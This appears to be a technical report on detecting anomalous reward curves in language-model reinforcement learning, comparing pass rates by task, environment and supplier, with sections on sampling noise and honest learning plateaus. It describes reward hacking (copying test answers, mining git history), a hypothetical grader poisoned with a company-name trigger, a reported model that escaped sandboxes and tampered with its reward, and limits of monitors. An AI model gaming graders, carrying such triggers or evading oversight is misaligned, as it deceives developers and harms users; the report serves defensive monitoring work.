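# Detecting Anomalous Reward Curves by Task, Environment and Supplier in Reinforcement Learning

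## Reward signals, environments and the suppliers who sell them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it try things, scoring each attempt, and shifting the system towards whatever scored well. Companies that develop large language models use it after a model's broader initial training on text. They set the model many thousands of tasks, from repairing software to filling in spreadsheets, and computer programs score the results. The developers write some of these tasks themselves and buy many others from outside companies. A task that gives high scores to bad work trains the model to do bad work, whether the fault is accidental or deliberate.

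Detecting anomalous reward curves means tracking the model's scores on each task during training and looking for tasks, groups of tasks or suppliers whose scores change differently from those of their peers. The method needs only the scores and a record of where each task came from. Because nobody has to read the model's outputs, it is practical to check every task, but the method misses any fault that doesn't affect the scores.

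The most direct evidence that faulty tasks do damage is an experiment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments, the settings in which a model attempts its tasks. Models had cheated in some of them during earlier training runs, and reviewers had judged that the rest allowed cheating. In simulated scenarios afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack pretend company infrastructure, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Because ordinary training contains a far smaller share of bad environments, the experiment is good evidence of the kind of harm they can cause but gives little indication of how much harm a few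 bad tasks among thousands would do.

### One training step

The RL literature calls the model in training the policy, which is mathematically a probability distribution over possible responses. At each step, the training program picks a batch of tasks and has the model attempt each one several times. Each attempt is called a rollout. The model generates words partly at random, so rollouts on the same task differ. A grader, which may be an ordinary program or a second language model with a marking scheme, scores each rollout, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

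One common recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the others on the same prompt. If the rewards in the group have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, then rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

and the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout in proportion to $A_i$. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success carries an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, no rollout stands out and the task teaches nothing at that step, a point Barber and Denain make in their survey of the environment industry for the research organisation Epoch AI.

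A patch that repairs the program and a patch that fools the tests both receive +1.73, because this calculation does not depend on how a rollout earned its score.

The pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader accepts at a given step, here two in eight, or 25%. The reward curve plots the pass rate or the mean reward against training steps.

### Environment, task, grader, supplier

Barber and Denain describe a typical coding example that starts from a past version of a software project with a known bug, taken from the project's git history. The environment is a sealed-off copy of a computer that holds that version, an operating system, and tools for reading, editing and running files. The task consists of a prompt asking the model to fix the bug, and a grader that runs the project's tests once the model has finished. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and the tests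 that passed before must still pass. The supplier is whichever company, team or contributor put all this together. Much of the raw material is real. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, suppliers spend heavily to buy from companies code repositories that contain both the bugs and the fixes their engineers made.

Some people in the industry use "environment" to mean a single container with one task in it, and others use it to mean a whole collection. The broader sense suits monitoring better. In that sense, an environment is the setting, and it may hold one task or hundreds, depending on how much it cost to build. Setting up a repository at a particular version is cheap, so a coding environment often holds just one task. A working imitation of Excel is expensive, and Barber and Denain found that such computer-use environments may support hundreds of tasks each.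 A thousand coding tasks can therefore mean a thousand environments, each with a reward curve based on little data, while a thousand spreadsheet tasks might share four or five environments. A fault in one of those spreadsheet environments can affect hundreds of tasks.

### The market for environments

Barber and Denain's account, from around the start of 2026, draws on calls and messages with 18 people at environment startups, younger AI labs and the leading developers. Demand for RL tasks was growing quickly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to developers using more computing power for RL, and RL training requires tasks.

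Specialist startups build almost only environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data but now sell environments too, and customers choose them mainly because they can staff a large project fast. AI developers also run in-house teams, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Makers of business software sometimes work with an AI developer to build environments around their own products. For monitoring, an in-house team counts as a supplier, and its tasks belong in the same comparison as those from outside suppliers.

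Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with rare prices of $20,000 for complicated software engineering. The environment costs extra: about $20,000 for a replica of a website and, in one interviewee's estimate, around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Spent only on tasks, such a contract would buy between 150 and 2,500 of them, so a developer with a dozen suppliers could easily receive more tasks than its staff can read carefully. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power per task during training, so a bad task can waste more in computing power than it cost to buy.

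Barber and Denain's interviewees struggled with managing experts and checking their work, not with finding them. "Maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck that people see," one founder said. Contractors may submit a language model's output without saying so. Building a grader that the trained model cannot cheat takes many rounds of revision. One researcher at a lab complained that most website replicas are hastily generated, buggy and useless. Suppliers also have to set the right difficulty, because buyers keep a task only while the model's pass rate stays within a useful range.

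@SkyeSharkie, a pseudonymous writer on X who worked at a training-data supplier until a layoff, gives a harsher account. Workers there could mark an environment as bugged, but the company strongly discouraged it because it reduced the volume of data. They were supposed to write tasks around the parts that still worked and leave the bugs in place. This is one person's unverified account of one unnamed company. If it is at all typical, though, faults come in clusters, because the same rushed process produces many environments and many tasks share the same broken replica, which is a good reason to record the supplier's name with every score.

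Suppliers also sell the same products more than once. On 11 November 2026 ChinaTalk reported that American suppliers sell to Chinese developers as well as American ones, and that data it had seen showed Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Once an environment exists, another sale costs almost nothing, and the environment loses value as models improve, so a supplier has good reason to sell it widely and soon. First versions often contain bugs or reward the wrong behaviour. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI use because they assume those products are good. An American developer that wants exclusive use may pay four or five times as much, and two founders gave Barber and Denain nearly the same multiple.

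The scale of this trade is uncertain. ChinaTalk put American suppliers' sales to Chinese developers at roughly half a billion dollars a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces this figure to Forbes, which got it from two entrepreneurs repeating what executives at Tencent and ByteDance had told them. The article also notes that the figure covers data labelling in general. ChinaTalk named nine companies, but its evidence varied by company and does not establish that all nine sold environments.

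A faulty or malicious environment that is resold can affect several developers' models. Each developer sees only its own scores, and the supplier may see none. Barber and Denain found that environment companies often cannot tell whether a customer uses their product for RL or for something else. Two buyers of the same environment could in principle compare reward curves to learn whether an anomaly comes from the environment or from their own training, though rivals have little reason to cooperate.

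An attack can also start outside the supplier. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March 2026 to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days. Lapsus$ claimed only to have stolen data, not to have changed any environments, but a group that can copy a supplier's source code is close to being able to edit it.

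### Four reasons for an odd curve

Suppose the pass rate on a task suddenly leaves its neighbours behind, or falls away from them.

One possible reason is a bug in the environment. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, draws on several years of reading rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models. It describes a sales-assistant environment whose simulated customer database returns records several minutes old when it is busy. The model makes a sensible decision based on those records, loses reward for it, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In other environments, files or settings from one rollout carry over into the next, and the model gains or loses reward for something it did not do. A bug may make the reward curve sag or wobble, and the curve may jump when somebody fixes the bug, even though the model has not changed.

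The second possibility is reward hacking, in which the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the environment without doing the intended task. In Auriel W's coding example, the grader checks only whether the tests pass, so the model reads the tests and writes code that returns the expected answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention a subtler trick, in which the model searches the project's history for the later version where the engineers had already fixed the bug. Once one rollout finds such a trick, the update reinforces it, and the pass rate can climb fast. Bugs and hacks overlap, since a hack needs a flaw to exploit. They can be told apart by whether the odd scores come from the model exploiting the flaw or would appear whatever the model did.

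A third explanation is poisoning, where somebody deliberately alters an environment so that training on it teaches a behaviour the developer does not want. In the bug-fixing task, a malicious contractor could rewrite the grader so that, whenever the prompt mentions a certain company, only patches that also switch off a security check receive full marks. The company's name is then the trigger, the input pattern that switches on the planted behaviour, and the finished model might write good code when the name is absent. The reward curve could dip while the model learns what the altered grader rewards, then recover. If few enough prompts are poisoned, the curve might not change.

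A sharp rise in reward may also mean that the model has improved. For example, it may learn to run the tests before it edits anything, which raises the pass rate on hundreds of repositories at about the same time. Training is meant to produce such improvements, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every sharp rise would also flag successful training.

The shape of the curve alone often won't distinguish these cases. A reward hack and a new skill can both produce a steep rise. Poisoners also have an incentive to make their work look like an honest mistake, since a reviewer who finds a sloppy grader will probably assume it was written in a hurry.

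### What a monitor takes in and puts out

The monitor takes one short record per rollout, containing the training step, the score, and identifiers for the task, environment and supplier. It computes pass rates and mean rewards for each task, environment and supplier, and measures how far each departs from comparable ones. It then lists the cases from most to least unusual and notes what is unusual about each, such as a pass rate that rose much faster than those of similar tasks. People work down the list, reading rollouts and inspecting graders. They cannot distinguish the four causes from the statistics alone, so a high rank is only a reason to investigate.

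Environment and supplier identifiers need careful definition. If a log treats each container as an environment for coding tasks and each imitation application as an environment for office tasks, its environment-level figures mix units of very different sizes. It can also be unclear whether to record the supplier or the developer as the owner of a purchased task after the developer's engineers rewrite its grader. The wrong choice could hide a supplier's fault or blame the supplier for one it didn't cause.

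### What developers have published

Anthropic's August 2026 post is the fullest public account of how a developer checks its environments. The company began building tools to catch bad behaviour learned in RL after Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it had noticed only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and a human had to decide on every flag. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after it was fixed.

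According to that account, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. A better detector would not have been enough without better handling of its flags. In February, Anthropic also discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model's text revealed the problem, and Anthropic does not mention an odd reward curve in connection with it.

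Anthropic later searched the transcripts of its RL runs for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The search followed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found instances of biased reasoning, but their rate did not rise over training, which Anthropic took as a sign that its environments do not directly reward it. This is closer to monitoring a reward curve because it follows a rate across training steps, but the rate measures a behaviour that a classifier has to find in the text.

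The August post does not mention comparing rewards by supplier. As of November 2026, no public account of a developer making this comparison was easy to find, although the long system cards for new models could include one. Developers may well make the comparison privately. A ranking of suppliers by how often their environments cause problems would be valuable to rival buyers and awkward for the suppliers, so a developer that had one would probably not publish it.

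## What a reward curve measures and how noisy it is

Everything the monitor tracks is arithmetic on the rollout records. Suppose that at training step $t$ the model makes $n$ attempts at a task and the grader accepts $k$ of them. The measured pass rate is

$$\hat p_t = \frac{k}{n}$$

The hat marks an estimate of the true pass rate $p_t$, the unobserved probability that the model at step $t$ gives an answer the grader accepts. For an environment or a supplier, the monitor divides the number of accepted rollouts across all its tasks by the total number of rollouts on those tasks.

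The step-to-step jump is $\hat p_t - \hat p_u$, where $u$ is the last step before $t$ at which the model attempted the same task. Step $u$ may be hundreds of steps before $t$, because each batch holds only a few of the available tasks.

Learning speed has two common definitions. One is the slope of a straight line fitted through the latest $m$ estimates,

$$b = \frac{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)(\hat p_j - \bar p)}{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}$$

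where $\bar t$ and $\bar p$ are the averages of the steps and of the estimates. von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to watching training runs, does this with up to 100 logged reward values. The other definition is the number of steps a task needs to reach a set pass rate. *CanvasAnneal* (2026), a paper on training diffusion language models, uses the threshold definition when it reports reaching a reward of 0.5 on one benchmark 18.8 times faster than its baseline. A threshold gives no answer for tasks that never reach it, and a noisy estimate can cross it early by luck.

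Time to first pass is the number of rollouts the model makes on a task before the grader accepts one. Counting rollouts is fairer than counting steps because training programs sample some tasks far more often than others.

The last quantity is the variance of the rewards within one prompt's group of rollouts. For scores of 0 or 1, it equals $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when half the rollouts pass and falls to zero when all pass or all fail. When a grader gives partial credit between 0 and 1, the mean reward replaces the pass rate $\hat p$ in this formula, which then gives the maximum possible variance. The noise figures below are therefore upper limits for such tasks.

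In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), the confusingly similar term "pass-rate reward" means a score for a single program, used in place of a plain 0 or 1. Models trained on it improved faster early on, but they ended up solving nearly the same training tasks as models trained on 0-or-1 rewards, with a difference of only 97 tasks. Two suppliers could therefore sell equivalent tasks that produce different learning speeds only because they use different scoring rules.

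### Correct answers and accepted errors

A pass means only that the grader accepted the answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, split the true pass rate into two parts:

$$p = p_G + p_H$$

The pass rate is $p = p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ is the probability of a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The hacked share, $q = p_H/p$, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 50%, the reward curve rises by 20 points, but correct answers fall from 36% to 30% of rollouts.

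In simulations with a simple model, Moya and colleagues varied only the initial hacked share. Reward rose in every case. Correctness rose with reward when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

They also prove that the training record cannot reveal whether the grader accepted wrong answers. Training depends on the grader's verdicts, not on whether the accepted answers were correct. If some accepted answers in a run were wrong instead of all being correct, but the verdicts were the same, the updates, later rollouts and whole record would have the same probabilities. A monitor that reads only this record must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases, even if the record includes every prompt, response and gradient.

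The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about what counts as correct. A person who reads the patch and understands the task has such information. Peer comparison adds a weaker kind, an assumption about how pass rates on honest tasks normally behave. If that assumption holds, an unusual curve is evidence that something about the task is different, but it doesn't show how much of the pass rate is $p_G$ and how much is $p_H$.

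A model can earn high reward while getting most answers wrong. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to given rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers made the task exploitable on purpose and had already shown the model examples of the cheat, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this happens in purchased tasks. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the findings to correct the training, correctness reached 95.2%.

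Their main analysis assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer. Real graders sometimes do, which makes the pass rate $p_G + p_H - p_M$, where $p_M$ is the probability of a correct answer that the grader rejects. Fixing an overly strict test lowers $p_M$ and immediately raises the curve, even though the model hasn't changed.

Even correct answers on training tasks may not reflect a general skill. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a model on 1,516 environments and measured its pass rate separately. The pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and stayed in that range, while the training reward kept rising. The paper concluded that the model kept fitting the training environments after it had learned whatever transferred.

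### Sampling noise

If the rollouts are independent and the true pass rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured pass rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the chance of seeing no pass at all is $(1-p)^n$. Roughly two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the truth when $n$ is large and $p$ is not close to 0 or 1.

| Rollouts | SE at a true 3% | Chance of no pass at 3% | SE at a true 50% |
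|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0 points | 78% | 17.7 points |
| 16 | 4.3 points | 61% | 12.5 points |
| 64 | 2.1 points | 14% | 6.3 points |
| 128 | 1.5 points | 2% | 4.4 points |

Training usually uses rollout counts in the upper rows. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 8 rollouts per task, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used 16, which it describes as a standard setting.

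The standard error formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near zero. If a task has no passes and the monitor substitutes 0% for the unknown $p$, the standard error is zero, and the first pass afterwards appears infinitely many standard errors above the expected rate. It is safer to ask which true pass rates could plausibly have produced no passes. With 8 rollouts, a true pass rate as high as 31% still leaves a 5% chance of no passes. With 64 rollouts, a true pass rate of 4.6% leaves about the same chance.

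Jumps are noisier than pass rates because each is the difference between two estimates. With equal numbers of rollouts, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, which gives 25 points for two groups of 8 at a true pass rate of 50%. A task whose true pass rate stays at exactly 50% will appear to change by 50 points or more, such as from 2 passes in 8 to 6 in 8, about one time in thirteen. The true pass rate of a sound task can also jump, because models sometimes learn abruptly.

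Fitting a slope averages out some of the noise. With ten visits to a task, 8 rollouts per visit and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error of the slope is about 1.9 points per visit, or 17.5 points from the first visit to the last. If the model truly improved by 18 points over those visits, the expected slope would be only about one standard error above zero.

Time to first pass varies even more. At a true pass rate of 3%, the first pass takes 33 rollouts on average. Half of all such tasks produce one by the 23rd rollout, which falls in the third visit at 8 rollouts per visit, but about one in twenty still has none after 96 rollouts, or twelve visits. Two identical tasks can therefore easily look very different on this measure.

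Visits to each task are also rare. The first training stage in Zhang and colleagues' work had 11,086 tasks and used 256 rollouts per update. With even sampling, each task would have come up about once every 346 updates. A thousand updates would then give each task about three points on its curve, and a slope fitted to them is almost useless.

Pooling tasks by environment or supplier produces more data, but less than the number of rollouts suggests. Rollouts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together because some tasks are easy and others hard. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance of the pooled pass rate by

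$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of rollouts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between two rollouts on the same task.

Kim and colleagues had a model attempt each of the 7,500 questions in a mathematics training set 128 times, which gives an idea of how large $\rho$ can be. The average pass rate was 82.6%, but 2,455 questions had no failures and another 2,147 had at most seven, so the remaining 2,898 must have averaged about 57%. These counts alone imply a $\rho$ of at least about 0.24. If $\rho$ is 0.25 and each task has 8 rollouts, the variance is 2.75 times what the simple formula gives. A sample of 64 rollouts over eight tasks at a 50% pass rate then has a standard error of 10.4 points instead of 6.3.

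A monitor can remove most of this extra noise by comparing the same tasks at both steps, though the comparison then uses fewer rollouts. The effects of shared faults are harder to remove. For example, a simulated database can go stale and fail every rollout running at that moment.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail, each gets a GRPO advantage of zero. In practice the training program adds a small constant, often around $10^{-6}$, to the group's standard deviation $s$ to avoid dividing zero by zero. In a mixed group, a pass gets an advantage of about $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and a failure about $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$, so a single pass among eight rollouts gets +2.65.

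Implementations differ in how they compute $s$. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts, while the released configuration in *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by one less than that number. When two of eight rollouts pass, each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 under the first convention and +1.62 under the second. Anyone who recomputes advantages from logged rewards needs to know which convention the training program used.

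The average size of a task's push on the model also depends on the pass rate. Kim and colleagues show that under GRPO it scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a 50% pass rate and 0.17 at 3% or 97%. Some developers drop the division by $s$, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed, and the push then scales with $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate and 0.03 at 3% or 97%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by $s$ favours questions on which the answers vary little, while not dividing gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most instructive.

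Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same model on different sets of questions, without dividing by $s$, and averaging its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 40.6% before training, 40.7% after training on the 2,147 questions it almost always solved, and 44.0% after training on the same number of questions with pass rates near 50%. The second set came from a harder collection, so the two sets may differ in more than difficulty, but the result fits the formula.

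The variance is therefore worth tracking alongside the pass rate. A flawed task has the most influence while its pass rate is in the middle of the range. Once the model has mastered the exploit and every rollout passes, the task stops changing the model, and removing it does not undo what the model learned. Variance is only a rough guide to influence, but developers can measure a task's share of the gradient directly.

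### How selection distorts the record

Developers select which tasks to use and eventually drop them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, partly because a task that nobody has solved may be impossible. A task with a true pass rate of 3% would fail the 64-rollout test 14% of the time. Tasks with a true rate of 1% would pass it 47% of the time, and those that passed would have an average measured rate of 2.1%, so their curves would, on average, begin with a drop caused entirely by selection.

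One interviewee suggested discarding a task at a pass rate of around 70% and moving on to harder ones. Suppose an environment holds ten tasks, two with a pass rate of 72% and eight with 30%. Retiring the two easy tasks lowers the environment's pass rate from 38% to 30%, although the model is as good as before. If the developer judges tasks by groups of 8 rollouts, a task with a true pass rate of 50% will reach the 70% threshold by chance in about one group in seven.

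Retirement also shortens the most interesting curves. If the model discovers a hack that takes a task from 10% to 100%, the task may cross the 70% retirement threshold after two or three points. A monitor that covers only active tasks would then miss it, so monitoring has to include the histories of retired tasks, with a record of when and why each one was retired.

Sampling can depend on the pass rate in subtler ways. For coding and terminal tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave 20% of the sampling budget to unsolved tasks, 60% to tasks the model had solved at least once and 20% to tasks from earlier stages. Within the 60%, the weight of a task depended on its latest measured pass rate $\hat p$:

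$$w = \exp\left[-\frac{(\hat p - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right]$$

The program picks a task that passed all of its latest 8 rollouts (weight 0.011) about 90 times less often than one that passed 2 of 8 (weight 1). One lucky group of 8 rollouts can therefore keep a task's curve at 100% for a long time. The program also temporarily suspends unsolved tasks after repeated failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that the training reward may not show a clear upward trend under this scheme, since the mix of tasks keeps changing.

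Comparisons between runs have a similar problem. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) notes that the rewards for its two model sizes are not directly comparable because the models were trained on differently selected data.

Some training programs discard groups in which every rollout got the same reward, because such groups provide no training signal. *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* notes that the actual mix of training data can then differ from the planned mix. The effect on pass rates is worse. If a monitor sees only the surviving groups of 8, a task with a true pass rate of 1% appears to have a rate of about 13%, a 3% task appears to be at about 14%, and a 97% task at about 86%. The monitor therefore needs the scores from before the program discards any groups.

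### What existing dashboards plot

Public training tools mostly report metrics for the whole run. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training program, lists the overall mean reward, the mean and spread for each reward function, the fraction of samples in groups with no variation in reward, and measures of response length and of how much the model has changed. It lists nothing by environment or supplier. Tunix, another training library, logs the mean, highest and lowest reward in each batch, plus each reward function by name.

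Hugging Face's documentation used to define `reward_std` as the average standard deviation within groups, but the current version defines it as the standard deviation over the full batch. If the model always passes half the tasks in a batch and always fails the other half, the batch-wide figure is 0.5, the maximum for scores of 0 or 1, even though every group has a standard deviation of zero and the model learns nothing.

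This matters because *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) calls the spread within groups the most important metric for GRPO, points readers to `reward_std` for it, and suggests an alert when it falls below 0.05. If `reward_std` is computed across the whole batch, that alert would not fire in the example above. The paper's recommended dashboard puts this spread first, alongside mean reward and the model's drift from its starting point, and has no breakdown by environment or supplier.

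verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for the training of diffusion models, keeps the quantities apart. It logs the average standard deviation within groups and, separately, the share of groups with none. The documentation treats a share that stays above 0.5 as a sign that the tasks are too easy or badly matched to the model, and notes that the average usually declines first.

Some researchers publish separate curves for broad domains. The CantoneseLLM v2 report plots the validation reward for each environment, including a multiplier for answering in the right language. Zhang and colleagues also plotted each environment separately, but smoothed the curves with a moving average. Averaging over ten points makes a chart easier to read, but it spreads a sudden jump over ten points, so a fault is harder to notice. In both cases, an "environment" is a whole field of work, such as coding, and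 covers far more than a single supplier would normally deliver.

The data for finer curves often exists already. With Hugging Face's program, a developer can write a separate reward function for each environment that returns no score for other tasks, and should then get a separate curve for each. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the documentation for a commercial training service, describes a file of rollout summaries that includes the reward, group number and tags for every rollout. A developer who put the task and supplier names in the tags could compute all the quantities in this section from that file. The documentation also describes two gaps. The records omit groups that the program dropped for having constant rewards. And by default the program saves the full text for only four groups per iteration, so when a monitor flags a task, the reviewer may have its scores but no rollouts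 to read.

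## Plateaus, jumps and reversals in the learning of honest tasks

A model can fail every attempt at a sound task for hundreds of training steps, then learn to solve it almost every time within a few dozen more. On other sound tasks, the pass rate rises, falls and rises again. Faults produce similar curves, so the null model, which describes statistically how honest environments behave, has to allow for these patterns.

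### Why progress comes in steps

Many tasks need a long chain of correct steps but reward only a correct final answer. Small gains in the model's reliability at each step therefore add almost nothing to the pass rate at first, and a great deal later. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical theory of this effect in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.

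Their artificial task gives the model a starting state and $L$ operations to apply in order. The model already knows how to carry out any single operation, and training has to teach it which one comes next. Let $\Delta$ be the model's edge at each step, meaning the probability it gives the right next state minus the probability it gives an unrelated wrong one, and let $d$ be the number of possible states. The pass rate on tasks of length $L$ is then roughly

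$$\frac{1}{d} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L$$

where $1/d$ is the chance of a lucky guess. The learning signal from these tasks is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$, which is tiny when the model is bad at them and tiny again when it has mastered them.

Suppose the edge is 0.9 at every step. Leaving out lucky guesses, the model solves 59% of 5-step tasks and 0.9% of 45-step tasks. If the edge improves to 0.99, it solves 95% and 64%. The same improvement looks like steady progress on the short tasks and a jump on the long ones. The contrast is sharper in the full theory because the edge at any moment is smaller on longer tasks.

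Training usually mixes easy and hard tasks, and Huang and colleagues modelled this with a series of task lengths, each $R$ times the one before. Short tasks teach the model skills that longer ones also need. If $R$ is small, the model starts to pass some tasks of the next length while the current length still supplies a strong signal, so progress continues from one length to the next. If $R$ is large, the model has almost perfected the shorter tasks before it passes any of the next length. By then the signal from the shorter tasks has nearly vanished, so the model improves slowly and the pass rate on the longer tasks stays on a plateau. Once the model begins to pass the longer tasks, they supply a strong signal and the pass rate rises sharply. The paper calls this unscheduled progression from easy to hard an implicit curriculum.

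The theorems measure the plateau from the step at which the model passes 99% of tasks at one length to the step at which it passes 1% at the next. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the plateau lasts about

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,C-1}$$

steps when the gaps are large, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest length in the mix, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is roughly the longest task the model can learn without help from easier ones. With moderate gaps the plateau is shorter by a factor of at least $d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}$. In both cases the rise from 1% to 99% takes at most about $L_{\max}/\eta$ times the new length, which is far less than the long plateau.

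The theory covers a one-layer network with half its weights frozen, and it defines difficulty only as task length. Huang and colleagues point out that hard real tasks may also need rarer skills. A small simulation close to the theory behaved as predicted for lengths 5, 15 and 45. With lengths 5 and 35, the longer tasks stayed near zero throughout, so this run shows the plateau but no jump.

### Multiplication with and without the middle rungs

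The same researchers then trained two ordinary language models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, to multiply two $N$-digit numbers. The grader accepted only the exact product. They trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 8 rollouts per prompt, and tested each model every 25 steps on 200 unseen problems of each length.

When trained on problems of a single length, the smaller model passed 90% within 100 steps on three-digit and four-digit problems, but scored zero on five-digit problems for all 1,000 steps. The larger model learned four-, five- and six-digit problems and generalized to lengths from three to nine digits.

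The mixtures tested the theory more directly. The smaller model trained either on every length from three to nine digits or only on three, six and nine. The larger model trained on either four, six and ten digits or four, ten and eighteen. In the mixtures with small gaps, the pass rate on each length began to rise quickly soon after the one below it, and the hardest length reached a non-trivial pass rate. With large gaps, the next length stalled for a long time, and the pass rate on the hardest length stayed at zero to the end of training.

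All of these tasks came from the same generator and had the same correct grader, but the nine-digit curve stayed flat or rose depending on which other tasks were in the training mix. In a real run, those other tasks may come from a different supplier. If a developer adds a batch of medium-difficulty tasks from one company, the model may suddenly start to solve another company's hard tasks, and a monitor that compares suppliers would show an unexplained jump in the second company's curve. A record of when each batch entered training would give the reviewer an obvious explanation to check.

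### Long silences in programming tasks

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found much sharper jumps on DELTA, their collection of synthetic programming tasks. In this field, "grokking" means sudden success after long stagnation. Part of DELTA adapts Manufactoria, an old puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions during its initial training.

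The researchers concentrated on one family of these puzzles, with 742 training tasks and 100 test tasks. The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of them even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a reward only for fully correct programs failed because no rollout ever earned the reward. They therefore began with partial credit for each test case a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

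Each step used 48 tasks and 16 rollouts per task, so the model returned to each task about every 15 steps. Before the jump, a monitor would have recorded about 29 visits per task with almost no successes. It would also have recorded a drop in reward when scoring switched from partial credit to all-or-nothing, though the model had not changed.

Another part of DELTA asks for programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. The same model trained on 6,000 such tasks in six families, and the pass rate stayed near zero until about step 200, when it jumped to around 70%. At 48 tasks per step, one pass through the set takes 125 steps, so the model had trained on most tasks only once or twice before the jump. Each task had too few data points to show a plateau, which could be seen only in the pooled curve.

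The jump appeared again in another Manufactoria family and in a 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer. In one of these runs, the pass rate collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the tasks, so a sudden fall can also occur in honest learning. On a harder family, the pass rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

Sun and colleagues also showed that the type of intermediate task matters, not only its difficulty. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target family. The model reached near-complete mastery of the target after an intermediate family that, like the target, involved recognising patterns in the tape, but it plateaued at a low pass rate after one that involved reading the tape as a number. Reusing stored successful rollouts made the jump come earlier, though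 the climb afterwards was slower. The timing of an honest jump therefore depends on the training recipe and related tasks as well as the task itself, and a supplier controls only the task itself. A newly found reward hack can produce a curve of the same shape, and a later section compares the timing of the two.

### Reversals, and how many are noise

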